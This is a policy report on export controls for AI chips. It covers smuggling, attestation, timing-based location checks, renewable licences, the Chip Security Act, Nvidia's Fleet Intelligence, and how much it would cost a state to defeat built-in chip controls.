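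That December, Kaspersky's researchers explained that the attackers had used an undocumented function in Apple's chips to bypass the phone's memory protection. They guessed that engineers had used the function for testing, or that Apple had included it by mistake. Outsiders could confirm that the function existed and that the attack worked, but nobody has been able to do the same for the Supermicro chip. Nobody has shown how the attackers learned of the function in Apple's chips, or that Apple helped them.

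Iranian officials have claimed that they found explosives in equipment for their nuclear programme. In 2012 a senior member of parliament blamed Siemens, which replied that it had no nuclear business with Iran. In January 2025 Javad Zarif, then a vice president, said that Iran had bought a platform for its centrifuges and found explosives inside it. Iran didn't show the equipment publicly in either case. The exploding pagers make Zarif's claim easier to believe, but they aren't evidence for it.

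### Bans based on who made the chip

The United States increasingly judges products by their manufacturer rather than by the kind of examination Huawei's evaluation centre attempted. In February 2026 the FAR Council (2026), which writes the federal government's purchasing rules, proposed a rule to carry out a ban that Congress had passed in 2022. From 23 December 2027, federal agencies would no longer be able to buy electronic products containing certain Chinese chips. JD Supra's *Proposed FAR Rule on Semiconductors* names the manufacturers as SMIC, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and Yangtze Memory (YMTC).

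The council justifies the ban on the grounds that backdoors and malicious firmware can be inserted at many points while a chip is being made, and are hard to find once the chip is inside a product. It bases this justification on what these manufacturers could do, and doesn't cite an altered chip from any of them.

For critical systems, the ban also covers products that use other products containing the chips. For example, an agency couldn't buy a drone control station if the drones contained the chips. Agencies may keep and maintain equipment they already own. Commercial products with no alternative source would have an extra year, until 23 December 2028.

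Sellers would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into where their chips came from and certify the result, but they could usually rely on certificates from their suppliers. If they later found a banned chip, they would have 72 hours to report it. The law allows up to 60 days, but the council wants a shorter deadline so that agencies have time to limit any damage.

The council took comments until 20 April 2026, and by the middle of the year the rule was still a proposal. The Pentagon's position on two of the manufacturers, CXMT and YMTC, was also unclear. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that on 13 February the Pentagon posted a new version of its list of companies with links to the Chinese military that left out both. The Pentagon withdrew that version within hours and gave no reason.

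A ban of this kind could stop a supplier from doing what Crypto AG did, even if nobody has found the hidden function. It does much less against tampering after manufacture. A buyer who checked only the manufacturer's name would have accepted both the IBM typewriters in the Moscow embassy and the Cisco routers that the NSA intercepted.

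## Location checks and remote limits in AI chips, 2024 to 2026

Since 2022 the United States Commerce Department has also limited exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. These chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. AI companies link thousands of them together to train models.

A June 2026 letter to Nvidia, published by the Senate Banking Committee, restates that companies need a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. The US government forbids sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips there and considers sales of the older H200 and the weaker H20 case by case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

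### Smuggling through third countries

Smuggling often starts with a legal sale. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, explained the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A distributor or shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips lawfully, relabels them and ships them on to China, and the shell company then disappears. Shipments can range from a handful of chips to 10,000. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes also bought restricted chips directly.

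The Commerce Department's export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, has few staff for this work. Tao Burga, a technology researcher quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, said the bureau had no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export.

Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers got more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Any such figure is rough, because smugglers hide their sales.

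Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence that any chips had been diverted. By December 2026 he had conceded that some had ended up in China, according to headlines on the Vietnamese site that published CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026). The company still considers the amount trivial. A spokesperson quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) put the diversion found in recent court cases at "less than one half of one percent". But that figure doesn't measure total smuggling, because court cases cover only what prosecutors have discovered.

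The same article describes how hard it is to locate a chip from its internet address. In October 2026 the security company Lava found 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips at addresses registered in China. Lava warned that this didn't prove the chips were there, because their owner could be routing traffic through China from somewhere else. Supporters of location checks want better evidence of a chip's location than its internet address.

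### Proving which chip is replying

A location check first has to establish which chip it is dealing with. It does this by attestation, as in Ledger's wallets. A certificate from the manufacturer lets others check the signature that each chip makes with its secret key. A check then works like this:

1. A server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip combines the number with a record of the firmware it is running and signs the result with its secret key.
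3. The server checks the signature and compares the firmware record with an approved one.

The random number stops the chip's holder from reusing a recorded reply. Nvidia's products already include attestation. James Petrie, a security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the key needed for location checks is already inside the processors.

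The method depends on the key staying secret. Since someone who has the chip might extract a stored key, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip instead by the tiny physical differences that manufacturing leaves even between chips of the same model. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that an experiment produced unique identifiers for Nvidia H200s this way, but the technique is still at the research stage.

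### Timing the reply

Attestation shows which chip replied but not where it is. To find that out, the server can time the reply. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance d in kilometres can be at most

d = 200 × t/2 = 100t

A reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds therefore comes from a chip within 1,000 km of the server.

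Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore, where the server is. A chip on Hainan, a Chinese island about 2,000 km away, would need at least 20 milliseconds to reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip isn't on Hainan or anywhere in mainland China, but it could still be in Malaysia or on Sumatra.

The chip is usually much closer to the server than the maximum distance calculated from the reply time, because cables rarely run in a straight line and the network equipment and the chip need time to handle the message. For example, a chip in Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from a server in Singapore. If the cable is 450 km long and the handling takes three milliseconds, the reply arrives after 7.5 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 750 km of the server.

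A radio link can be faster than fibre because radio waves travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A cautious inspector would therefore use that speed, which raises the maximum distance for a 10-millisecond reply from 1,000 to 1,500 km but still excludes Hainan.

The holder can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so a fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby. A slow reply proves very little. If the Singapore chip takes 40 milliseconds to reply, it may be 4,000 km away or on a congested network, and someone has to investigate.

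Using several servers at known locations, called landmark servers, narrows the area where the chip could be, because it must be within range of all of them. El Español cites an analysis by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which found that even under the best conditions the method can hardly locate a chip to within less than about 20 km. A distance of 20 km adds 0.2 milliseconds to a round trip at the speed of light in fibre.

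That is precise enough to tell most countries apart, but checking a chip near a border requires a nearby server and a fast connection. Hanoi, for example, is about 140 km from China. A server there could rule out that a chip was in China only if the reply arrived within about 1.4 milliseconds, which leaves very little time for the network and the chip to handle the message.

Satellite navigation is more precise, but its signals don't get through the walls of a data centre, and they are easy to fake. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another option, in which neighbouring systems keep checking that they can reach one another. These checks show that the systems are still together but not where they are, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection.

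The timing method has worked in a demonstration with Nvidia H100s, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. Chips already in use would need only a firmware update to support it. In 2024 IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, assuming 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. Even the later estimate is small compared with the illegal trade the system is meant to police, since one recent prosecution in New York involved $2.5 billion worth of diverted Nvidia servers.

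A chip can't reply to a timing check if it is switched off, in storage or disconnected from the internet. An inspector could treat a long silence as suspicious, but the chip may only be broken or in a warehouse. According to summaries on CSET's *export controls* page, timing checks are more cost-effective than physical inspections, and the best system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections.

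The rules also cover more than location. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on where a chip is from checks on who has access to it and what they do with it. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and a timing check would show only that the chip is where it should be.

### Licences and limits on linking

A location check only gives information, which someone then has to act on. A chip that needs a renewable licence would enforce the rule itself by stopping or slowing down if the rule-setter refused to renew the licence.

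The licence would be a short message that the rule-setter signs for one chip. The chip would check the signature before accepting the licence, and could include a fresh random number in each licence request so that the chip's holder couldn't reuse an old licence. The chip would also have to measure how much of the licence it had used. Since the holder could set an ordinary clock back, a design could count the chip's working cycles instead.

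Shorter licences disable a smuggled chip sooner, but they make customers more dependent on the licensing server. Suppose each licence lasts 30 days and an inspector discovers that a chip has gone to China. The inspector can block the next renewal, but the chip will keep working until the current licence runs out, which takes 15 days on average. With one-day licences, the average falls to half a day, but a server failure lasting more than a day would shut down every honest customer's chips too.

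The off-switch design mentioned at the start of the report is one such proposal. No AI chip on the market is known to need a renewable government licence to run. The Deye solar inverters that stopped working in 2024 are a precedent for the basic idea.

A fourth kind of control would limit how fast chips exchange data. A chip could be built to exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips, which it would identify by attestation, and slowly with all others. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If each chip had to send 200 gigabytes after every training step, this would take half a second at 400 gigabytes a second, but more than three minutes at one gigabyte a second. Small groups of chips would still be useful for running finished models, but would be impractical for training the largest ones.

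Nvidia has already sold a cruder version of the proposed control. The American export rules of 2022 were based partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made the A800, a version of its A100 for the Chinese market with the connection speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The A800's limit applied to every connection, whereas the proposed control would distinguish between approved partners and others. The government dropped the speed criterion in 2023.

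| Control | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Shows which chip is replying and what firmware it runs | In use |
| Timing checks | Limit how far away the chip can be | Demonstrated on H100s; Nvidia's tool also uses delay data |
| Renewable licences | Stop or slow the chip if nobody renews them | Proposal |
| Limits on linking | Make large groups of chips impractical | Fixed speed cuts already sold; approved groups are a proposal |

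### The Chip Security Act and the H20

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would have required "chip security mechanisms" in high-performance AI chips before export. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. The bill didn't prescribe a method, but its sponsors said the technology existed.

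Companies would have had 180 days to comply after the bill became law. Critics called this unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. That objection is much weaker for timing checks if the chip already contains the key. IAPS estimated that the work could take as little as six months.

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification. That month, industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked Congress to reconsider the "burdensome" requirements and to carry out a full technical review first.

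On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the export limits on China. The regulator published no evidence, but cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips.

Nvidia therefore had to assure a Chinese regulator that its chips contained no hidden controls while American lawmakers were asking for controls. It replied in August that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports. The company argued that hackers could exploit any such feature and cited the Clipper chip as a warning.

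The comparison with Clipper fits a remote off-switch better than a timing check. Stolen Clipper keys would have exposed private calls, and a remote off-switch would create a similar risk, because anyone who gained control of the licensing system could shut down other people's computers. A timing check doesn't let anyone read the data on a chip or turn the chip off. Transformer pointed out at the time that location checks didn't need a kill switch or a backdoor, and that the bill didn't require either.

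The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes from the 2025 text doesn't support this, because it only bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. A manufacturer could still choose to add such a mechanism.

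In its statement, Nvidia also distinguished hardware backdoors from optional software that the user controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone. By that standard, a tracking tool was acceptable as long as customers could decline it.

Nvidia also had a commercial reason to worry, because foreign customers might avoid chips that report to the American government, whatever the chips reveal. If many switched to Huawei or another Chinese supplier, the United States would lose sales and its control over the chips those customers use. When Transformer examined this argument in September 2025, Chinese chips were still far behind in quality and production volume, so customers who disliked the checks had no equally good alternative, although that could change.

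### From "potentially infeasible" to a requirement

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but didn't say whether it would help against smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

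The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, nevertheless opposed the Chip Security Act again in March 2026, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "Untested" was an exaggeration, since the method had worked on H100s, but a demonstration with a few chips doesn't prove that it would work reliably on hundreds of thousands.

That month the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version of the bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text, which allows physical measures as well as software, firmware and hardware ones. The Commerce Department could choose "periodic on-site audits or inventories" instead of timing checks. The deadline is one year instead of 180 days, and the mechanism need only be reliable "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the bill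 becomes law.

Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. The objection is fair, since a data centre's owner could also bring in borrowed chips for an announced count, much as the Soviets could switch off their implants when they knew a search was coming. Attestation would help because an inspector could check that the chips in the racks were the ones on the export licence.

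In November 2026 Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill, described Nvidia's position differently to MIT Technology Review. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) quotes him as saying that Nvidia's representatives responded to the tracking measures in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has publicly confirmed the conversations, but his account is consistent with what Nvidia's own tool could already do.

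By then the bill had much more support in Congress. American prosecutors were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, over suspected smuggling to China. Press reports had also revealed Huang's ties to a Megaspeed executive.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neocloud" providers (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. The stated purpose is to let them prove the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security audits them. Nvidia will also keep sending people to check customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that this was a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

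According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs a small open-source program on each server. The program reads data from the chips without changing anything and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The tool supports the last three generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but provides attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It therefore doesn't attest the H100, the Hopper model that researchers used to demonstrate timing checks.

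The data include temperature, power use and network delays. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool uses the delays to assess whether chips are where they are allowed to be. CafeF adds that the data are signed with a certificate from the chip's manufacture. Nvidia hasn't explained how it will verify locations in an audit. That matters because a delay measured by a trusted landmark server is better evidence than one reported by software on the customer's own machine.

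Nvidia also hasn't announced when the requirement starts. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company hasn't disclosed any penalties or enforcement procedures. The threat of losing future supplies may be enough to make an honest company comply. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a reseller with a base in Malaysia, said his firm would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for their chips.

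Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, by Nvidia's count. That is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have sent to China in two years. Its customers chose to install it, which a shell company that plans to disappear has no reason to do. The requirement could still make it harder for a neocloud to resell chips quietly, since the company would have to explain why the chips had stopped reporting.

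Nvidia is also applying new Commerce Department rules, in force since 19 November, meant to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in other countries over the internet. Martin reports that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because the government considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal.

### The defence bill

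The Senate had already put the Chip Security Act into its version of the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports to China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but hadn't endorsed them.

On 4 December the Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland reported that all three measures would go into the final package. The day before, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, who said the changes to the three measures were minimal. As of 5 December, Congress had neither released the final text nor passed the package, so the Chip Security Act wasn't yet law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more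 than half a century, so the act has a good chance of passing.

The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline and the president signs it this month, the requirement would have to be in place by December 2027.

The Act is about locating chips and, as Infobae points out, wouldn't let anyone disable one that had been diverted. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors, with each chip verifying its licence before it connects. A chip that failed the check could be kept offline, which is much closer to the kill switch that Nvidia and China both objected to.

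## Could a state defeat controls built into chips?

A licence check like the one Foster wants is useful only if whoever holds the chip can't remove it. Past cases of tampering provide some evidence on whether a state could do that, though less than they first seem to. The table lists the main cases in which someone recovered the altered equipment or code, or an official inquiry confirmed the tampering.

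| Case | Who had custody at the time | Time before discovery | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Thing | Makers of the carving, or workers in the residence | Months to seven years | A radio search while the ambassador dictated |
| Embassy typewriters | Probably Soviet customs | Six months to nearly eight years | X-rays, after an ally's warning |
| Crypto AG machines | The manufacturer | About 50 years | Leaked CIA and BND histories |
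| Stuxnet | Probably engineers or contractors | Nearly three years | An antivirus company found a copy |
| Juniper firewalls | An intruder in the manufacturer's code | Three years | The manufacturer found the altered code |
| Hezbollah's radios | Mossad, as manufacturer | About ten years | The explosions |
| Hezbollah's pagers | Mossad, as manufacturer | Seven months | The explosions |
| Hardware wallets | Unknown | Unknown | Thefts, and people who opened wallets |

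Operations that nobody has discovered are missing from the table, so implants may typically last longer than it suggests.

In all these cases an outsider deceived the holder, so they are mainly evidence about how well buyers inspect what they buy. A state that holds a controlled AI chip, by contrast, knows the control is there and wants to remove it.

Cases in which the attacker held the hardware are better precedents, and they are discouraging for whoever sets the rules. Matt Blaze bypassed the Clipper chip's wiretap access without opening the chip, and Roger Johnston's team defeated every kind of seal it tried. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the iPhone as a success because its hardware blocks unauthorised apps. But hobbyists have repeatedly found ways to install such apps, mostly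 through software flaws. All of these attackers had far less money than a state, but none of them had to alter the circuitry of a modern processor.

### What the holder would have to do

A location check doesn't stop a chip from working, so a state that has already received smuggled chips can keep them off the internet. The missing replies then become a problem for the company that bought the chips, which may no longer exist. Middlemen who want to keep buying chips have the most need to fool the check. O'Gara and colleagues explain that if a holder can read a chip's private key, a second device could use the key to answer from the permitted place while the real chip works somewhere else. In 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could undermine the attestation of current processors.

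A renewable licence forces the state to attack the hardware, because it has to make every chip it wants to use run without permission.

Limits on linking chips may take much less work to defeat. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry combined results between groups of chips that are supposed to be separate. A holder might not need to tamper with anything. Ansari cites start-ups that trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections, and one project whose computers exchanged results only every 38 minutes. It was still unclear whether such methods could keep up with the largest models.

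### How the task compares with espionage

A state that holds the chips has far more time to tamper with them than a spy does, and it has spares if it ruins some. It needs to hide the tampering only if someone will inspect the chips, and nobody inspects smuggled ones. Computer hardware has also been altered on a large scale before. O'Gara and colleagues cite 2023 reports of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI data centres.

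The physical work is much harder, though. Most of the implants in the table sat beside the target's chips or changed its software. Neither approach removes a check inside the processor unless the processor's firmware has a flaw. Changing the circuitry means working on features smaller than the most common ion-beam tools can resolve, according to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. The altered chip must still run reliably at full speed. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the same complexity makes it harder for defenders to find a trojan.

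The off-switch design tries to make such editing impractical by spreading up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Together, the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Each block controls a small operation that the chip needs, and allows it only while the block has an unused allowance from a valid licence. The allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so an attacker gains nothing by restarting the chip.

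Suppose the attacker tries to disable the blocks one at a time, each edit succeeds 99.9% of the time, and a single failure ruins the chip. The chance that all 10,000 edits succeed is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045

or about one in 22,000. But a flaw that all the blocks share, such as a mistake in the way they check licences, could defeat them all at once. The paper therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block that use different cryptography.

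Ansari doubts that the 40,000 transistors allotted to each block leave enough room for defences against voltage disturbances and against attackers who infer secrets from a chip's power use. The main version of the design stores only a public key, so it has no secret to leak, but voltage disturbances remain a concern. Ansari also judges that off-switches still need research and have no working prototype.

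### Which attackers designers have in mind

A threat model describes the attackers that a design has to withstand. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) introduced the distinction between covert and open attackers that O'Gara and colleagues adopted. A state that secretly breaks an agreement it has signed would be a covert attacker, while one with a stock of smuggled chips could attack openly. The CNAS paper also describes a minimally adversarial setting, in which attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. A large cloud company with a reputation to protect might be such an attacker.

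CNAS found that manufacturers don't typically design commercial chips to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has physical access. It recommended making chips tamper-evident first, which could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally.

Ansari sorts attackers by their resources. Companies that want to avoid a rule will mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks, and existing protections can largely deal with these attacks. Well-funded groups could also physically attack selected chips. States have laboratories that can edit circuits, but Ansari considers it economically implausible that even they would do this to thousands of chips one by one. A more serious danger is that a state inserts a backdoor during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would then contain it.

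A state that expects to receive the chips could tamper with the control before they are made. The off-switch design builds the public key for checking licences into the circuitry. An intruder who replaced that key with their own in the design files could issue licences for all the chips. Juniper's intruder made a similar change to the firewalls' firmware, where they altered one constant.

*Embedded Off-Switches* recommends auditing the final design and then taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available countermeasures, concludes that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends combining several.

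The off-switch design is meant mainly to resist a secret non-state project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. The paper treats a state that attacks openly as a more ambitious case, so even this unusually strong design comes with no guarantee of stopping one.

The research institute RAND has a finer scale that matches five levels of security to five levels of attacker, up to the most capable states. RAND's 2026 report applies the scale to AI developers' technical secrets, not chips, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) uses the top level of attacker to set a target for hardware. It notes that FIPS 140-3, the American standard for cryptographic equipment, wasn't written with states explicitly in mind, and calls for stricter specifications.

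*AI Security Priorities* cites estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance against states. CNAS gave the same range in January 2024, two and a half years earlier. The newer figure may repeat the older one, but it is no evidence that the work is much closer to completion. Ansari adds four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

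AI chips are hard to protect partly because engineers developed much of the existing tamper protection for small, cool devices such as smart cards. AI chips draw hundreds of watts, so an enclosure has to release a lot of heat while keeping intruders out. It also has to avoid false alarms. If each enclosure wrongly disabled its chip once in 1,000 years on average, a data centre with 100,000 chips would still lose about two a week.

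### The cost of unlocking each chip

An attacker pays once to discover a method and then again for each chip. If the one-time cost is F, the number of chips is N and the work on each chip costs v, the average cost per chip is

F/N + v

Suppose the state spends $50 million discovering the method, then $500 applying it to each of its 50,000 chips. The cost is 50,000,000/50,000 + 500 = $1,500 per chip. These and the other figures in the table are illustrative, because nobody has published real ones.

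| Situation | One-time cost | Chips | Work per chip | Average cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One method works on all chips | $50 million | 50,000 | $500 | $1,500 |
| The same method, but few chips | $50 million | 500 | $500 | $100,500 |
| Five designs, each needing its own method | $250 million | 50,000 | $500 | $5,500 |
| Every chip needs laboratory work | $50 million | 50,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 |

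An extra $1,500 adds 5% to the price of a $30,000 chip, which would hardly deter anyone. Small groups would pay much more per chip because they have few chips over which to spread the one-time cost. The rule-setter can make an attacker pay that one-time cost again by varying the design, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, or by fixing known weaknesses in each new generation.

The most effective defence in the table is to force the attacker to do separate laboratory work on each chip. The attacker would also ruin some chips. If one in five breaks, the loss adds a quarter of a chip's price, or $7,500, to the cost of each of the four that survive.

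Even so, the total for 50,000 chips at $21,000 each is $1.05 billion, which a large state could afford. Time might be a bigger obstacle. If each chip takes a laboratory one day, 50 laboratories would need 2.7 years to process them all. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips have a useful life of around three years, so many would be close to obsolete by the time the state could use them.

### One secret for all chips or one for each

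If all chips shared a secret, the attacker would be in the first row of the table. The state could spend $50 million extracting the secret from one chip and then use it to imitate any other. It could also sell or give the secret to others, who would pay almost nothing. The rule-setter couldn't cancel the secret without locking out every honest customer. Crypto AG's weak algorithms had a similar problem.

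If each chip has its own key, someone who extracts one can imitate only that chip, and the rule-setter can cancel that key without affecting anyone else. A smuggler who wants 1,000 missing chips to appear present has to extract 1,000 keys. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that each chip generate its own key, because a key created elsewhere and copied in could leak on the way. Simmons's colleagues in treaty monitoring wanted sealed sensors to generate their own keys too.

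Some secrets are still shared even when each chip has its own key. The manufacturer needs a key to certify that chips are genuine, and whoever issues licences needs one to sign them. Anyone who stole the licence-signing key could unlock any chip without opening it. *Embedded Off-Switches* therefore suggests using different licence-signing keys for different batches, so that one theft would affect only some of the chips.

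### Inspecting a stock of chips

A holder who wants to stay on good terms with the rule-setter has to worry about inspections, because one altered chip could expose the whole operation. The selection formula for treaty sensors becomes simpler when the stock is large. If a share p of the chips has alterations, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

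If 1% of the chips have been altered, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one altered chip. The size of the stock hardly matters, so 300 chips are enough whether the holder has 50,000 or 500,000.

If only 0.1% of chips have alterations, the same sample has a 26% chance of including one, and inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips for a 95% chance. Sampling therefore works well for licences, because a holder who wants to evade them has to alter thousands of chips. It is less useful for limits on linking chips, where altering a few might be enough.

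The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they miss half, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 falls from 95% to 78%. Inspectors can't image every chip in the sample with an electron microscope, because imaging a large chip takes years and destroys it. They would have to rely on seals, enclosures and electronic tests, and Johnston's experiments give little reason to trust seals unless inspectors have had good training.

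Smugglers can also move genuine chips after an inspection. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. The smuggler installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Testing a sample would not have exposed the scheme, because all the chips were genuine and in the right place on the day of the inspection.

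Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed had the same limitation. Jensen Huang said the company had examined all of Megaspeed's sites and counted every unit, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). Nvidia promised in December 2025 to visit again, but in November 2026 it declined to say whether it had. Unannounced return visits and attestation between visits would help, but not with chips that the holder never declares or with a state that refuses to let inspectors in.

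### A control in the wrong hands

Buyers worry about the opposite danger, that the manufacturer or someone else will use the control against them. In *'Kill switch'*, Sharma (2026) gives the example of a country whose defence system depends on foreign chips that the manufacturer could turn off if export rules required it. Sharma also notes that there is no widely documented case of a company such as Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting to disabling chips remotely over an export violation. The lack of such cases is limited reassurance, because renewable licences are still only a proposal.

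Outside attackers are a threat as well as the manufacturer. *Embedded Off-Switches* warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the key that signs licences, all the chips that depend on it would permanently stop working. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an agency with access to sensitive information and the power to restrict chips would attract attackers even if it never misused that power. The Juniper case showed how easily an intruder can take over an existing mechanism.

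Supporters reply that a control doesn't have to work like Clipper. CNAS argues that well-designed controls need neither secret monitoring nor a backdoor, and gives Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as a better model. Apple's example shows that manufacturers can build reliable security hardware that customers accept. But the Secure Enclave protects Apple's customers against thieves, while a state that buys a controlled AI chip may see the control only as a restriction.

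Some buyers could benefit, though. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments able to verify where chips are might have less reason to extend export bans to more countries. They propose limiting the controls to the most powerful data-centre chips, which made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. They also note that authoritarian governments already have many other means of digital surveillance, so it is unclear how much these controls would add.

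**Open designs.** *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes an open-source control that outsiders could audit. Buyers would still need to check that their chips matched the published design, perhaps by taking apart a random sample, as in the treaty proposals. Taking chips apart would teach a hostile state a lot about the control, so the approach works best for designs that don't depend on secrets inside the chip. O'Gara and colleagues would publish only the control, to protect the rest of the manufacturer's design. Buyers then couldn't rule out a hidden function elsewhere in the chip.

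Several parties could share control of the licence key so that none could use it alone. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect such hardware to be most useful in international agreements. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) considers arrangements in which both sides verify the hardware and its code.

Requiring more signatures makes licences harder to forge but easier to block. If n parties hold parts of the key and any k of them can sign a licence, a thief needs k parts, but n − k + 1 parties can block all licences by refusing to sign. With five parties and three required signatures, a thief needs three parts, and three parties can block licences. If all five must sign, theft becomes much harder, but any one government can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

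Software updates don't have this problem, because a chip that rejects an update usually keeps working. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips accept changes to the control only when several countries have approved them. Ansari notes that nobody has implemented a detailed design for sharing this authority between governments.

A control that can't turn a chip off is much less dangerous to the chip's buyer. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitors chips but can't disable them, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

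Accounts differ on who sees the results. Jacobs writes that Nvidia can tell when its chips appear in places where they aren't allowed. Infobae, citing Bloomberg, reported in early November that the tool didn't by default require customers to share their location with Nvidia or the American government. A buyer would want a written agreement on who sees the results, since a list of where a country keeps its AI chips could help an enemy.

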